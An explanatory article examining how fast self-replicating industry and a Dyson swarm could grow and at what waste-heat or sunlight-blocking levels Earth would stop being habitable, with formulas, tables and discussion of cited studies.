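# Rapid expansion into space and whether Earth would stay habitable

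## What is rapid expansion, and what does Earth need to stay habitable?

Rapid expansion into space means the spread of a civilization, or of machines acting for it or against it, beyond its home planet at close to the maximum speed physics permits. Physicists, engineers and futurists have described how this might happen, mostly in the same steps. Industry on Earth grows until it can set up factories in space. Those factories mine asteroids, moons or small planets and use the material to build more factories. Eventually they build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch much of its light. The swarm then powers the launch of probes to other stars and galaxies, where the process can start again.

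If planners cared only about expanding into space as fast as possible, would people on Earth survive? Factories on the ground release heat. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun may block sunlight on its way to Earth, or warm the planet with the infrared light it gives off. Builders short of material might also want to use Earth itself, because it is a large store of rock and metal close to the Sun.

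### Origins

The British novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined stars enclosed by light-trapping structures in *Star Maker* (1937). In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* that astronomers look for such structures. A civilization that captures all of its star's light must still get rid of the energy as heat, so the enclosed star would look like a dark object about the size of Earth's orbit, glowing in the infrared.

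Dyson used figures for our own solar system to show that such a structure was not absurd. He calculated that industry growing 1 percent a year would become a trillion times larger in roughly 3,000 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere twice as far from the Sun as Earth is, would make a layer two to three metres thick, which he called a shell. No known material could hold up a rigid shell of that size against the Sun's gravity, so later designs use a swarm of collectors, each in its own orbit.

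Dyson imagined construction taking millennia, but Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, described a much faster plan that begins by dismantling Mercury. They calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough energy to start colonising every galaxy within reach. Dyson wanted to find aliens, and Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any. None of them set out to study what would happen to Earth.

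### What physics allows and what people will build

Almost none of this machinery exists. Armstrong and Sandberg use a method they call exploratory engineering, which means working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and could plausibly come within the reach of future engineers. They concede that checking compatibility with physics is much easier than judging what future engineers could build. Calculating that a machine breaks no law of nature doesn't establish when, how or whether anyone will build it.

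They bridge the gap with two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature. This includes making machines that copy themselves, because living things do so. An acorn, for example, weighs about a gram and uses sunlight to build a large structure that makes more acorns. Their argument depends mostly on the second assumption, that people can automate any task they can perform. If it holds, the size of a job is no longer an obstacle, and even dismantling a planet requires only time, energy and enough machines to make more machines.

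The mass of a single component shows how much room these assumptions leave. Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, the self-copying payload, from the probe, the whole craft that carries it, and they settle on a replicator of 30 grams. A detailed and deliberately cautious design from 1980 had a 500-ton replicator, almost 17 million times as heavy, which needed 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg defend their plan by noting that most of its steps have alternatives, so the plan could still work if one design failed. This reasonably supports their claim that expansion is possible but does little to show that it will happen. For the sake of the calculation, they also assume that all of humanity wants to colonise the universe, though they think such a complete focus on one goal is unlikely. Dyson was just as careful: "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our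 system."

The figures in this literature are therefore best read as estimates of what a determined and competent builder could do. Such estimates suit the question about Earth quite well, since we already assume a builder who cares only about expansion.

### What "as fast as possible" could mean

An expansion-maximizing schedule is a plan that puts the speed or the final extent of expansion above everything else. The definition leaves open what the planner is trying to maximize, and there are at least three candidates:

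- Earliest first probe. The planner wants one working probe on its way to another galaxy at the earliest possible date, whatever state everything else is in.
- Earliest full swarm. The planner wants to capture nearly all of the Sun's output as soon as possible, for whatever purpose.
- Greatest final reach. The planner wants to end up with as many galaxies as possible. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of range, so delay has a price, but the date of the first launch matters only through its effect on the final total.

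These goals may have different consequences for Earth. A swarm that caught only 1 percent of the Sun's light could collect the estimated six hours' worth of sunlight in 25 days. A planner who cares about the first probe, or about the final reach, might therefore have little use for the other 99 percent of the swarm, but one who wants the full swarm needs the material to build all of it. A planner racing to launch a first probe would also want to avoid even a month's delay, while one who wants the greatest reach may accept a delay if it makes failure less likely.

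### The powers involved

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The power of the sunlight reaching Earth is its intensity in space, 1,361 watts per square metre, multiplied by the area of Earth's disc.

| Quantity | Power (watts) | Compared with world energy use | Kardashev number |
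|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0.73 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 times | 1.12 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 million million times | 2.06 |

The last column refers to a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for ranking civilizations by the power they use. Popular accounts often say that a Type I civilization uses all the sunlight that falls on its planet. Kardashev's own definition, which Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) reprints, was more modest: a technological level close to Earth's at the time, or about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II commands the output of its star and Type III that of its galaxy. Later writers made the scale continuous. In the form that Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use, the number is

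K = (1/10) log₁₀(P / 10⁶ W),

where P is the power in watts. One whole step on this scale is a factor of ten billion, so the small difference between 0.73 and 1.12 hides a 9,000-fold increase.

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so nearly all the growth the table allows would have to happen away from the planet.

### What sets Earth's temperature

A planet gains energy from sunlight and from any heat released on it, and it loses energy by radiating infrared light to space. A warmer surface radiates more. If the gains exceed the losses, the planet warms until the two match again, and this condition is its energy balance. Balbi and Lingam write it, for each square metre of the planet on average, as

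(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴.

S is the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. The equation divides it by four because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. A is the share of sunlight reflected, about 0.3 for Earth. Q is waste heat, which nearly all used energy eventually becomes. On the right, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units), and τ represents the greenhouse effect, with a smaller τ meaning that less of the surface's radiation escapes.

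Earth now absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. A surface at 288 K, or 15 °C, radiates 390, so τ must be about 0.61. Without any greenhouse effect, the same sunlight would keep the surface at only 255 K, or −18 °C. Waste heat hardly matters yet. Balbi and Lingam estimate it at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air.

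The equation treats the planet as a single point and leaves out changes in cloud and ice unless the user adds them. It still shows how expansion could affect Earth's climate, even from space. Collectors between Earth and the Sun lower S, while industry on the surface raises Q. Infrared radiation from a hot swarm would add to the heat gain on the left-hand side.

The energy needed to use Earth as raw material depends on its binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull all of a body's material apart against its own gravity. Dyson estimated that dismantling and rearranging Jupiter would take about 10³⁷ joules, as much as the Sun gives off in 800 years.

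### When Earth stops being habitable

Here, "habitable" means that people and other large animals can live outdoors. A civilization able to build a Dyson swarm could presumably keep some people alive in sealed, cooled buildings on a ruined planet, or in orbit above it. Passing one of the limits below would therefore not by itself mean human extinction, but survival would depend on machinery and on someone's willingness to run it.

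The lowest limit, about 6 K of fast warming, rests largely on a computer experiment by Strona and Bradshaw (2018), *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change*. They built 2,000 "virtual Earths", filled them with food webs of invented species whose tolerance for heat and cold followed real data, and heated or cooled each planet step by step. When species died only from temperatures they could not tolerate, diversity fell slowly. When species also died for lack of food, diversity collapsed at around 5 °C of warming or cooling. Under heating, the losses began with plants, because the plants in the data tolerate less heat than the animals that depend on them.

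Strona and Bradshaw support their result with the end-Permian extinction, which nearly wiped out life on Earth and coincided with a warming of about 6 °C. Their comparison with the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs counts against the result. The impact may have cooled the surface by 16 °C within three years, three times the change needed to doom planetary life in the model, yet many groups of animals and plants survived. Strona and Bradshaw suggest that these groups survived in local refuges, which the model lacks because its temperature change is nearly uniform. The model also leaves out the sea and the evolution of new species. The 6 K figure is best taken as a warning level for ecosystems rather than the point at which life ends, and it is the least certain of the limits here.

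At about 12 K of warming, the danger to people is more direct. A resting human body produces around 100 watts of heat and must shed it through the skin, which stays at or below 35 °C. *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) uses wet-bulb temperature to measure the risk. This is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, sweating no longer helps, and several hours of exposure should kill humans and other mammals. The highest values in their data were about 31 °C. In their climate model, small zones passed 35 °C once the world had warmed by about 7 °C, and with 11 to 12 °C of warming those zones covered the places where most people now live.

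This limit is generous because it assumes a naked person resting in the shade, soaked with water in a gale. In laboratory tests at Penn State, volunteers began to lose control of their body temperature at wet-bulb readings of 30 to 31 °C in humid heat and 25 to 28 °C in dry heat. Vecellio, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Greatly enhanced risk to humans*, use such measured values instead of the theoretical 35 °C. Newer climate models also reach 35 °C at less warming than older ones did. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that, in these models, the Persian Gulf and South Asia pass that threshold in some years after only 3 to 4 °C of global warming. Much of the planet would therefore become dangerous well before warming reached 12 K.

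The next threshold depends much less on the biology of particular species. At a surface temperature near 330 K (57 °C, or 42 K above today's average), a planet enters a moist greenhouse. Water vapour becomes plentiful high in the atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space, so the planet gradually loses its oceans. Balbi and Lingam put the threshold at 330 K, with a margin of 10 K either way because it varies with the planet and the model. Unprotected people would have died long before the oceans ran low, but beyond this threshold Earth would also begin to lose the water that any later recovery of life would need.

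Earth must also stay warm enough to avoid freezing over. Obase, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth*, abruptly dimmed the Sun in a detailed model of the atmosphere and ocean. Sea ice covered every ocean after about 1,330 years with 94 percent of present sunlight, and after 430 years with 91 percent. With 96 percent, the seas stayed partly open for the full 2,000 years of the run. In the frozen state, the air averaged about −33 °C in the tropics and −73 °C near the poles.

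A 6 percent loss of sunlight would cool Earth by only about 4.4 K if the planet's reflectivity stayed fixed. The rest of the cooling comes from ice, which reflects far more light than open water, so each advance of the ice cools the planet further. The strength of this feedback depends on how bright a model makes its snow, and Obase and colleagues think their bright snow may explain why their simulated Earth freezes so readily. Earlier models with today's continents froze only at losses of 8 to 10.5 percent. The new runs also used the preindustrial carbon dioxide level, about two thirds of the present one, and the extra gas in today's air would make freezing harder. A reasonable estimate for the danger point is a permanent loss of between 6 and 10 percent of sunlight. Harm would start at smaller losses, because the 4 or 5 K of cooling that comes before runaway freezing is already close to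 the level at which Strona and Bradshaw's simulated food webs collapsed.

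## How fast can industry that copies itself grow?

Self-replicating industry means machines that mine, refine and build more machines like themselves with little outside help. A 1979 calculation by NASA's Telefactors Working Group shows why planners of large space projects keep returning to the idea. A single 100-ton automatic plant on the Moon would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, according to Freitas and Merkle's account in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). If the plant and its copies could each build another plant every year, there would be 1,024 plants after ten years, and together they could finish the job in about six more. The starting size matters much less than the doubling time, which is how long the industry takes to double its capacity. Landing ten plants instead of one would save only a little over three years.

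### How a factory copies itself

A machine can, in principle, copy itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) explains how the mathematician John von Neumann imagined this working. His machine first follows the instructions on a memory tape to assemble a second machine from loose parts. Then it copies the tape and gives the copy to the new machine. Because the machine copies the tape directly, the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on without end. Living things reproduce in much the same way.

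Von Neumann's machine found its parts ready-made. A real factory must make them from rock, and in the summer of 1980 a NASA study sketched one that would do so on the Moon. Reporting on that study, Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a 100-ton "seed" that lands, unpacks itself within a year and then grows outward as a disc. The work has six parts:

- Mining. Robots resembling small front loaders strip soil from a circular pit around the factory, haul it in and carry the waste back as landfill.
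- Refining. Chemical plants separate the soil into minerals and use hydrofluoric acid to extract the useful elements.
- Making parts. Casting machines pour metal and molten basalt into moulds, and lasers finish the pieces that need close tolerances.
- Assembly. Robots fetch parts from a warehouse, fit them together, inspect the result and install it at the factory's edge.
- Power. A roof of solar cells, three or four metres above the ground, spreads as the factory does. Estimates of the seed's demand run from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, which gives an idea of how rough the design is.
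- Control. A central computer schedules everything, although people on Earth could run the machines remotely instead.

The time one round of copying takes depends mostly on the mass of the equipment divided by the mass of new equipment it makes per year. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a first set of lunar machines that weighs 7.7 tons and includes eight 3D printers, which together make 4 kilograms of parts an hour. Running 70 percent of the time, the set would make about 25 tons a year, or its own weight in less than four months. But the first metals made on the Moon would be poor, and machines built from them would weigh about 2.5 times as much, so a round would take more than nine months. Metzger and colleagues also assumed printers several times faster than the commercial ones of their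 day. With the commercial printers, a round could take as long as ten years. To shorten it, they propose printing moulds and casting most of the parts.

### Closure and the last few percent

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a system can make. Freitas and Zachary apply the idea to energy and information as well as matter, since a factory can also depend on outside power or instructions. They call the items it has to import "vitamin parts", which are typically light and hard to make, such as microchips and precision bearings.

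If a factory that copies itself has to import even a small share of its mass, its imports must grow as fast as it does. A 100-ton factory that doubles every year and makes 99 percent of its own mass needs one ton of imports in the first year, 512 tons in the tenth and more than half a million tons in the twentieth. If rockets can deliver only 100 tons a year, the factory can add at most 10,000 tons a year, however fast its own machines work, and its growth is no longer exponential. On Earth, the output of chip plants limits growth in the same way.

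In a model by Metzger and colleagues, without local chip-making, the mass of chips that Earth had to launch rose exponentially and became unaffordable within a few decades. They therefore plan for the Moon to make 90 percent of its electronics in the third generation of machines and all of them by the sixth, which means building the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, wants to avoid chips. His *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) treats closure of nearly 100 percent as the most critical requirement. He told Space.com, in *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, that making solid-state electronics on the Moon would be "virtually impossible", and proposed vacuum tubes instead. In slides published by NASA, he gives parts several jobs, so that electric motors also serve as flywheels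 that store energy. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts from a list of materials available on the Moon and designs the machine around them. Ellery's approach makes closure easier, but vacuum tubes are far bulkier than chips, so a factory controlled by them would have much less computing power for its weight.

Rare elements cause a similar problem. For each element n, Freitas and Zachary define an extraction ratio,

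Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ Iₙ),

where Oₙ is the element's share of the finished product, Iₙ its share of the soil and Eₙ the fraction that refining recovers. The element with the highest ratio decides how much soil the factory must process. A factory that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. Their own design uses 18 elements and needs 45. In either case, more than 90 percent closure takes only 2 to 14 kilograms. So the last tenth costs far more than everything before it, and a builder in a hurry has good reason to redesign machines around common elements.

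### The main designs

The 500-ton, 500-year replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg used for comparison comes from Freitas (1980), *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*. The 500 tons include only the equipment that lands on a moon of a giant planet, while the whole craft with its fuel weighs 10.7 million tons. In the first 500 years, a 443-ton seed grows into a 346,000-ton factory, doubling every 52 years. The factory then needs another 500 years to build a single new probe. About two thirds of the rock it digs in that time is for molybdenum, a metal that makes up less than two parts per million of the moon Freitas assumed.

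Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt published a much faster design in 1995, for deserts on Earth. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, a large solar array and a colony of specialised machines, called auxons, use sunlight, dirt and air to build more of both. Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes the auxons as suitcase-sized robots that run on ceramic tracks between the panels, with diggers that scrape an inch of soil off the desert floor. Each auxon weighs roughly 20 kilograms, and Freitas and Merkle put the replication time at about four and a half months (1.2 × 10⁷ seconds).

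The plan by Metzger and colleagues begins with machines that cannot copy themselves. People on Earth operate them remotely to build cruder machines, comparable to the technology of the 1700s, and each later generation improves on the one before. Over about 20 years, people land between 12 and 41 tons of equipment on the Moon. By the end of that period, the lunar industry has 156 tons of machines in the cheaper version of the plan and as much as 40,000 tons in the more expensive one. Metzger and colleagues assume that the industry then triples every year.

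| Design | Starting mass | Doubling or replication time | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's interstellar probe | 443 tons | about 52 years | Fusion power and robots that refine some 80 elements |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year | Full automation, fed by lunar soil |
| Lackner and Wendt's desert machines | about 20 kg each | about 4.5 months | A colony that makes everything from dirt, air and sunlight |
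| Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry | 12 to 41 tons in all | about 8 months, after a 20-year start | Early electronics and remote operators on Earth |

Freitas's seed is only about four times as heavy as NASA's, yet it takes some 50 times as long to double. Most of the difference comes from the designers' starting choices. Freitas fixed the 500 years in advance and sized the robots to fit, while the NASA team picked one year as a trial value and estimated what equipment that would take. Neither worked out how fast such a factory could grow. Small organisational choices matter too. According to Freitas and Zachary, NASA's factory reaches an output of about a million tons a year within ten years if finished machines start work before a whole copy is complete. If each factory builds its own complete copy alone, their formula gives only about 51,000 tons a year.

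Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, proposed a probe that engineers could build with current or near-term technology. It weighs under 100 kilograms, mines asteroids, and prints 70 percent of its own equipment from a paste of metal powder. It carries chips, solar cells and optics from Earth for its descendants, so replication stops when the supply runs out. Borgue and Hein attributed this limit to immature AI and immature printing in near-zero gravity. AI has improved greatly since 2020, so manufacturing is now the harder problem.

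### What works today

The world economy already copies itself, since its factories, mines and power stations make all the parts for new ones, but it uses the labour of billions of people to do so. No machine or small group of machines has yet copied itself from raw rock.

Engineers have demonstrated many of the capabilities that self-copying industry would need. Several teams have built robots that assemble copies of themselves, but only from prefabricated parts (Borgue and Hein). Earlier self-copying 3D printers could print only their structural parts, but *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication* (Minnick, LaRocco and colleagues, 2025) describes a printer that makes working motors, solenoids and a simple mechanical memory. In February 2026, Fabbaloo's *MIT Engineers 3D Print Fully Functional Electric Motor* reported on a machine that prints an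 electric motor from four materials in one job.

Control is still far from closure, however. Minnick and colleagues' printed memory holds 1,639 bits per gram. Freitas and Zachary estimated that a full description of the lunar factory would take 272 billion bits. Enough of this memory to store it would weigh about 166 tons, more than the seed itself.

Ordinary workshop chores are another gap. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes the Autofac, a machine shop shrunk to 50 kilograms, with a robot in place of the machinist. One commenter with experience in the trade objected that people still have to change worn cutting inserts and pull out tangles of metal shavings. The commenter thought software that could do these jobs would lead to exponential growth.

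Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn against extrapolating this, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of factory robot arms, a mature product, doubles only about every eight years. Human workers and the rest of the economy supply nearly everything that goes into these robots, so neither doubling time is a replication time.

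### The industrial explosion

In *The industrial explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would change if AI could do all the thinking and robots all the manual work. They expect growth in three stages.

In the opening stage, AI directs human workers. It brings ordinary workers closer to the best, runs firms better and moves people from desk jobs to physical ones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this gives a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. They assume that manual workers' productivity follows a bell curve. David Manheim objected that the best workers may be many times more productive than average, in which case the gain would be larger.

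In the next stage, robots can do every physical job, including building robots, so growth no longer depends on the number of people. In the last stage, the machines become very small, eventually reaching nanotechnology, machines that build things at close to the scale of molecules. A smaller machine has more surface for its weight and can take in material faster, so it can copy itself sooner.

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of the robots' first doubling time, both assuming today's physical technology. American manufacturers in 2022 produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they used. If all that value went into new equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one. The second estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of its own construction at a good manual worker's wage.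 A simple calculation gives five months, and corrections raise this to about a year.

These figures support each other less than they seem to, because both depend on today's prices. The factory estimate also leaves out mines and power stations, which generally need more capital for each dollar of output and would have to double too. A first doubling time of one to a few years therefore seems more reasonable than a firm figure of one year.

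Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up after that, because production gets cheaper as industries gain experience. In most of the sectors they list, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, uses biology to judge how fast such industry could grow, and discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week. Some bacteria double within hours, fruit flies within days and rats in about six weeks. These organisms show that such speeds are possible, but they don't set an upper limit, since evolution may not have found the fastest possible replicator, as a commenter on the essay suggested. However, animals are too generous a comparison for machines, because flies and rats eat sugars, fats and proteins that other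 organisms have already made. Freitas made the same observation about people, who need a chemical "stockroom" of food to reproduce. In factory terms, animals have low closure. Plants are a better match, and duckweed, a small floating plant, can double within days on light, air, water and dissolved minerals. But duckweed only makes more duckweed, and an industrial replicator must also be able to make everything else its builder needs.

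### Bottlenecks, ores and experiments

A single component that is slow to produce can hold back the rest. Denain and Rivière found that most robot parts are plentiful but precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint, are scarce. The entire world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. A common reply is that industry expands production of whatever is scarce, and Denain and Rivière think a large jump in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Their estimates assume human managers and workers and mostly leave out robots that build robots, so they describe the early stages of growth better than the later ones.

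Construction time is more stubborn. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Suppose that each unit of working equipment makes r units of new equipment a year, and that new equipment starts work after a delay of L years. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = r e^(−gL),

and the doubling time is 0.69/g years. If industry makes its own mass once a year, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from about 8 months to 12. If it makes its own mass every month, it would double in about three weeks without the delay, but with it the doubling time is nearly three months. Faster machines therefore help less and less unless builders also find a way to get new plants running sooner.

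Critics also expect poorer ores to hinder growth, since miners usually take the richest deposits first and must later dig and crush more rock for each ton of metal. Davidson and Hadshar answer that scarcity of one resource has never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. They add that the human body, a very capable machine, consists mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. This is a good reply about the long run. In the short run, the extraction ratios in Freitas and Zachary's study suggest a real difficulty, because machines like today's use many rare elements and redesigning them takes work.

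Some of the experiments in that work cannot be hurried. Engineers must test a new alloy or chemical reactor for a while to learn how it fails. A superintelligent AI might learn ten times as much from each trial, but on the usual learning curve this would be a one-time gain, and further progress would again depend on more production and trials. The curves are also unreliable when extrapolated far. Davidson and Hadshar extend theirs to the point where robots use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth. Their most aggressive version ends with a doubling time of less than a second, which no factory could achieve, and their cautious one ends with a doubling time of a few days.

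*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine counterarguments of this kind and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that we should not be highly confident in explosive growth, partly because nobody knows how much physical bottlenecks would slow it or how strictly governments would regulate. Regulation matters less for a planner who cares only about expansion, but the physical bottlenecks remain.

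### Growing a thousandfold

Ten doublings multiply capacity by 1,024. How long they take depends entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Roughly the pace of | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | An economy growing 2.3 percent a year | 300 years |
| 1 year | NASA's lunar factory, or the first self-building robots | 10 years |
| 1 month | Something between rats and fruit flies | 10 months |

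If learning speeds up growth as Davidson and Hadshar expect, the time in the middle row gets shorter. With a doubling time that starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, industry would grow a thousandfold in about five and a half years. It would take seven and a half years if the doubling time halved after every five doublings, and two years if it halved after every doubling.

A one-year doubling time is a plausible goal for fully automated industry that uses familiar kinds of machines. Doubling every month would require new factories that start work within weeks, and nobody has designed an industry like that in any detail. If energy use grew in proportion to industrial capacity, a thousandfold increase in capacity from today's level would raise energy use to about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ watts, a ninth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

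## How hot would industrial growth make Earth?

If industry on Earth's surface used a thousand times as much power as people use today, its waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 11 K, according to a formula that Balbi and Lingam derive from Earth's energy balance. Switching to clean energy would not prevent this warming, because greenhouse gases do not cause it.

### From waste heat to warming

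The derivation starts from the energy balance,

(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴,

where, as before, S is sunlight, A the reflected share, Q waste heat per square metre and T the surface temperature. Without waste heat, the planet would settle at a temperature T₀ that satisfies

(S/4)(1 − A) = τσT₀⁴.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the greenhouse term τ and the constant σ:

(T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S).

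Taking the fourth root, and writing ΔT for the warming T − T₀, gives

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1.

The fraction on the right compares waste heat with the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. T₀ is 288 K. Today's waste heat of 0.04 watts per square metre warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree. Each extra watt per square metre adds about 0.3 K at first, then slightly less as the planet warms, because a hotter surface radiates much more strongly.

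The formula can also be used to find how much waste heat would cause a given warming. For 6 K of warming, T/T₀ is 294/288, and its fourth power is 1.086. Waste heat must then equal 8.6 percent of the absorbed sunlight, or about 20 watts per square metre, which is roughly 500 times today's 0.04 watts. The table shows the same calculation for the other two heat limits.

| Warming | Waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of today's power | Doublings | At 1% growth a year | At 2% growth a year | Doubling every year |
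|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K (food webs may collapse) | 20 | 500 | 9 | 630 years | 315 years | 9 years |
| 12 K (lethal heat where most people live) | 42 | 1,060 | 10 | 700 years | 350 years | 10 years |
| 42 K (moist greenhouse) | 172 | 4,300 | 12 | 840 years | 420 years | 12 years |

The last row takes more than eight times as much power as the first but only three more doublings. Those doublings would take about a century at 2 percent growth, but three years for an automated industry that doubles every year.

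These are global averages. Industry is not spread evenly, so regions crowded with factories would get hot well before the planet as a whole did. According to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, waste heat already averages 0.39 watts per square metre over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe, up to 40 percent of the local effect of carbon dioxide.

### Why efficiency barely helps

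More efficient machines might reduce the heating, and there appears to be plenty of room for improvement. Balbi and Lingam estimate that conversion wastes half or more of the energy people use today. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T_H and releases it at T_C can turn at most 1 − T_C/T_H of that heat into useful work, and real power stations convert less.

Energy that does useful work also becomes heat. A train's motion eventually warms its brakes, the rails and the air, and a computer turns nearly all of its electricity into heat. The only exceptions are energy that leaves the planet and energy that stays stored in materials. The effect on the climate therefore depends on the total power people use. Greater efficiency lowers that total only if people don't use the saved power to do more.

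Suppose that engineers managed to cut the heat released per unit of output by a factor of ten. Industry could then grow ten times larger before reaching the same temperature. With steady growth at a rate a, the time needed to go from power P₀ to power P is roughly

t = (1/a) ln(P/P₀),

so a factor of ten adds 2.3/a years. That is 230 years at 1 percent growth and 115 years at 2 percent. For industry that doubles every year, it is three years and four months.

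### Why sunlight heats less than fuel

The energy source matters more. Fission, fusion and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in atoms and molecules. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, so they warm the planet only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover.

If panels with reflectivity Aₛ cover a share f of the planet, they collect (S/4)f(1 − Aₛ) watts per square metre of Earth's surface. The planet absorbs an extra (S/4)f(A − Aₛ). Dividing one by the other gives the new heat Qₛ that comes with each unit of collected power P:

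Qₛ = P(A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ).

A perfectly black panel has Aₛ = 0, so it adds only 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it collects. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) calculate in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* that fuel would reach the 12 K limit at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, whereas black solar collectors could supply 6.9 × 10¹⁶ watts before reaching it, though they would cover 40 percent of the planet. Covering all of Earth with such collectors would supply 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts and warm the planet by 27 K. According to the formula, the same power from fusion would warm it by 71 K.

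The comparison overstates solar power's advantage in one respect, because it counts all the collected light as useful. A black panel that turned 20 percent of the light into electricity would add 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 watts, so solar power's advantage shrinks from a factor of three to less than two. On the other hand, clouds reflect much of the sunlight that Earth sends back to space, and panels beneath them cannot capture that light. Open ocean reflects only about 7 percent of sunlight, so panels floating on it would hardly darken the planet.

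Sunlight that satellites or mirrors send down from space would otherwise have missed Earth, so it adds to the heat just as fusion does.

### Half a century of estimates

In a 1969 passage that Balbi and Lingam quote, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that heat from human energy use would be "comparable with the energy coming from the sun" within two hundred years if energy use kept growing as it was then. In 1975, the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner set a much stricter limit of 1 K of warming. He expected 2.1 × 10¹⁵ watts to cause that much warming, and estimated that energy use would reach that level around 2050 if it grew 7 percent a year.

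In 2008, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson estimated that industrial growth would warm Earth by about 10 K in 350 years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra later updated von Hoerner's work with newer data. Energy use had grown by only about 2 percent a year between 1975 and 2015, and at that rate fuel-burning industry would have warmed Earth by 12 K by 2370. At 7 percent, it would do so by about 2120.

The dates differ mostly because the assumed growth rates differ. Balbi and Lingam find that a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grows by 1 percent a year. They count from the start of industrial growth, around 1800. Energy use has risen almost thirtyfold since then, so the time left from today's level is shorter, as the table shows. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) objects that the historical record statistically rules out steady growth of 1 percent. This objection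 affects the dates but not the power at which Earth overheats.

Balbi and Lingam also estimate that a civilization on an Earth-like planet could reach a Kardashev number of at most 0.85 to 0.9. They generously assume that the planet is at the cold outer edge of the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which surface water can stay liquid. Waste heat can then grow until it makes up the difference in sunlight between the outer and inner edges.

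This ceiling does not agree with Balbi and Lingam's warming formula, probably because of a unit error. A Kardashev number of 0.9 means 10¹⁵ watts, or about 2 watts per square metre, which would warm Earth by only 0.6 K. The equation gives their range if the difference in sunlight is entered as a multiple of what Earth receives now, roughly 0.7 to 1.5, instead of in watts per square metre. With the units corrected, the method gives a Kardashev number of about 1.2. Earth is much nearer the warm edge of the habitable zone, and the warming formula gives 6 K of warming at a Kardashev number of 1.0 and 42 K at 1.1. The error also shortens the lifetimes they calculate from the habitable zone. It does not affect the times they calculate from the warming formula, so 1,000 years remains a fair round number.

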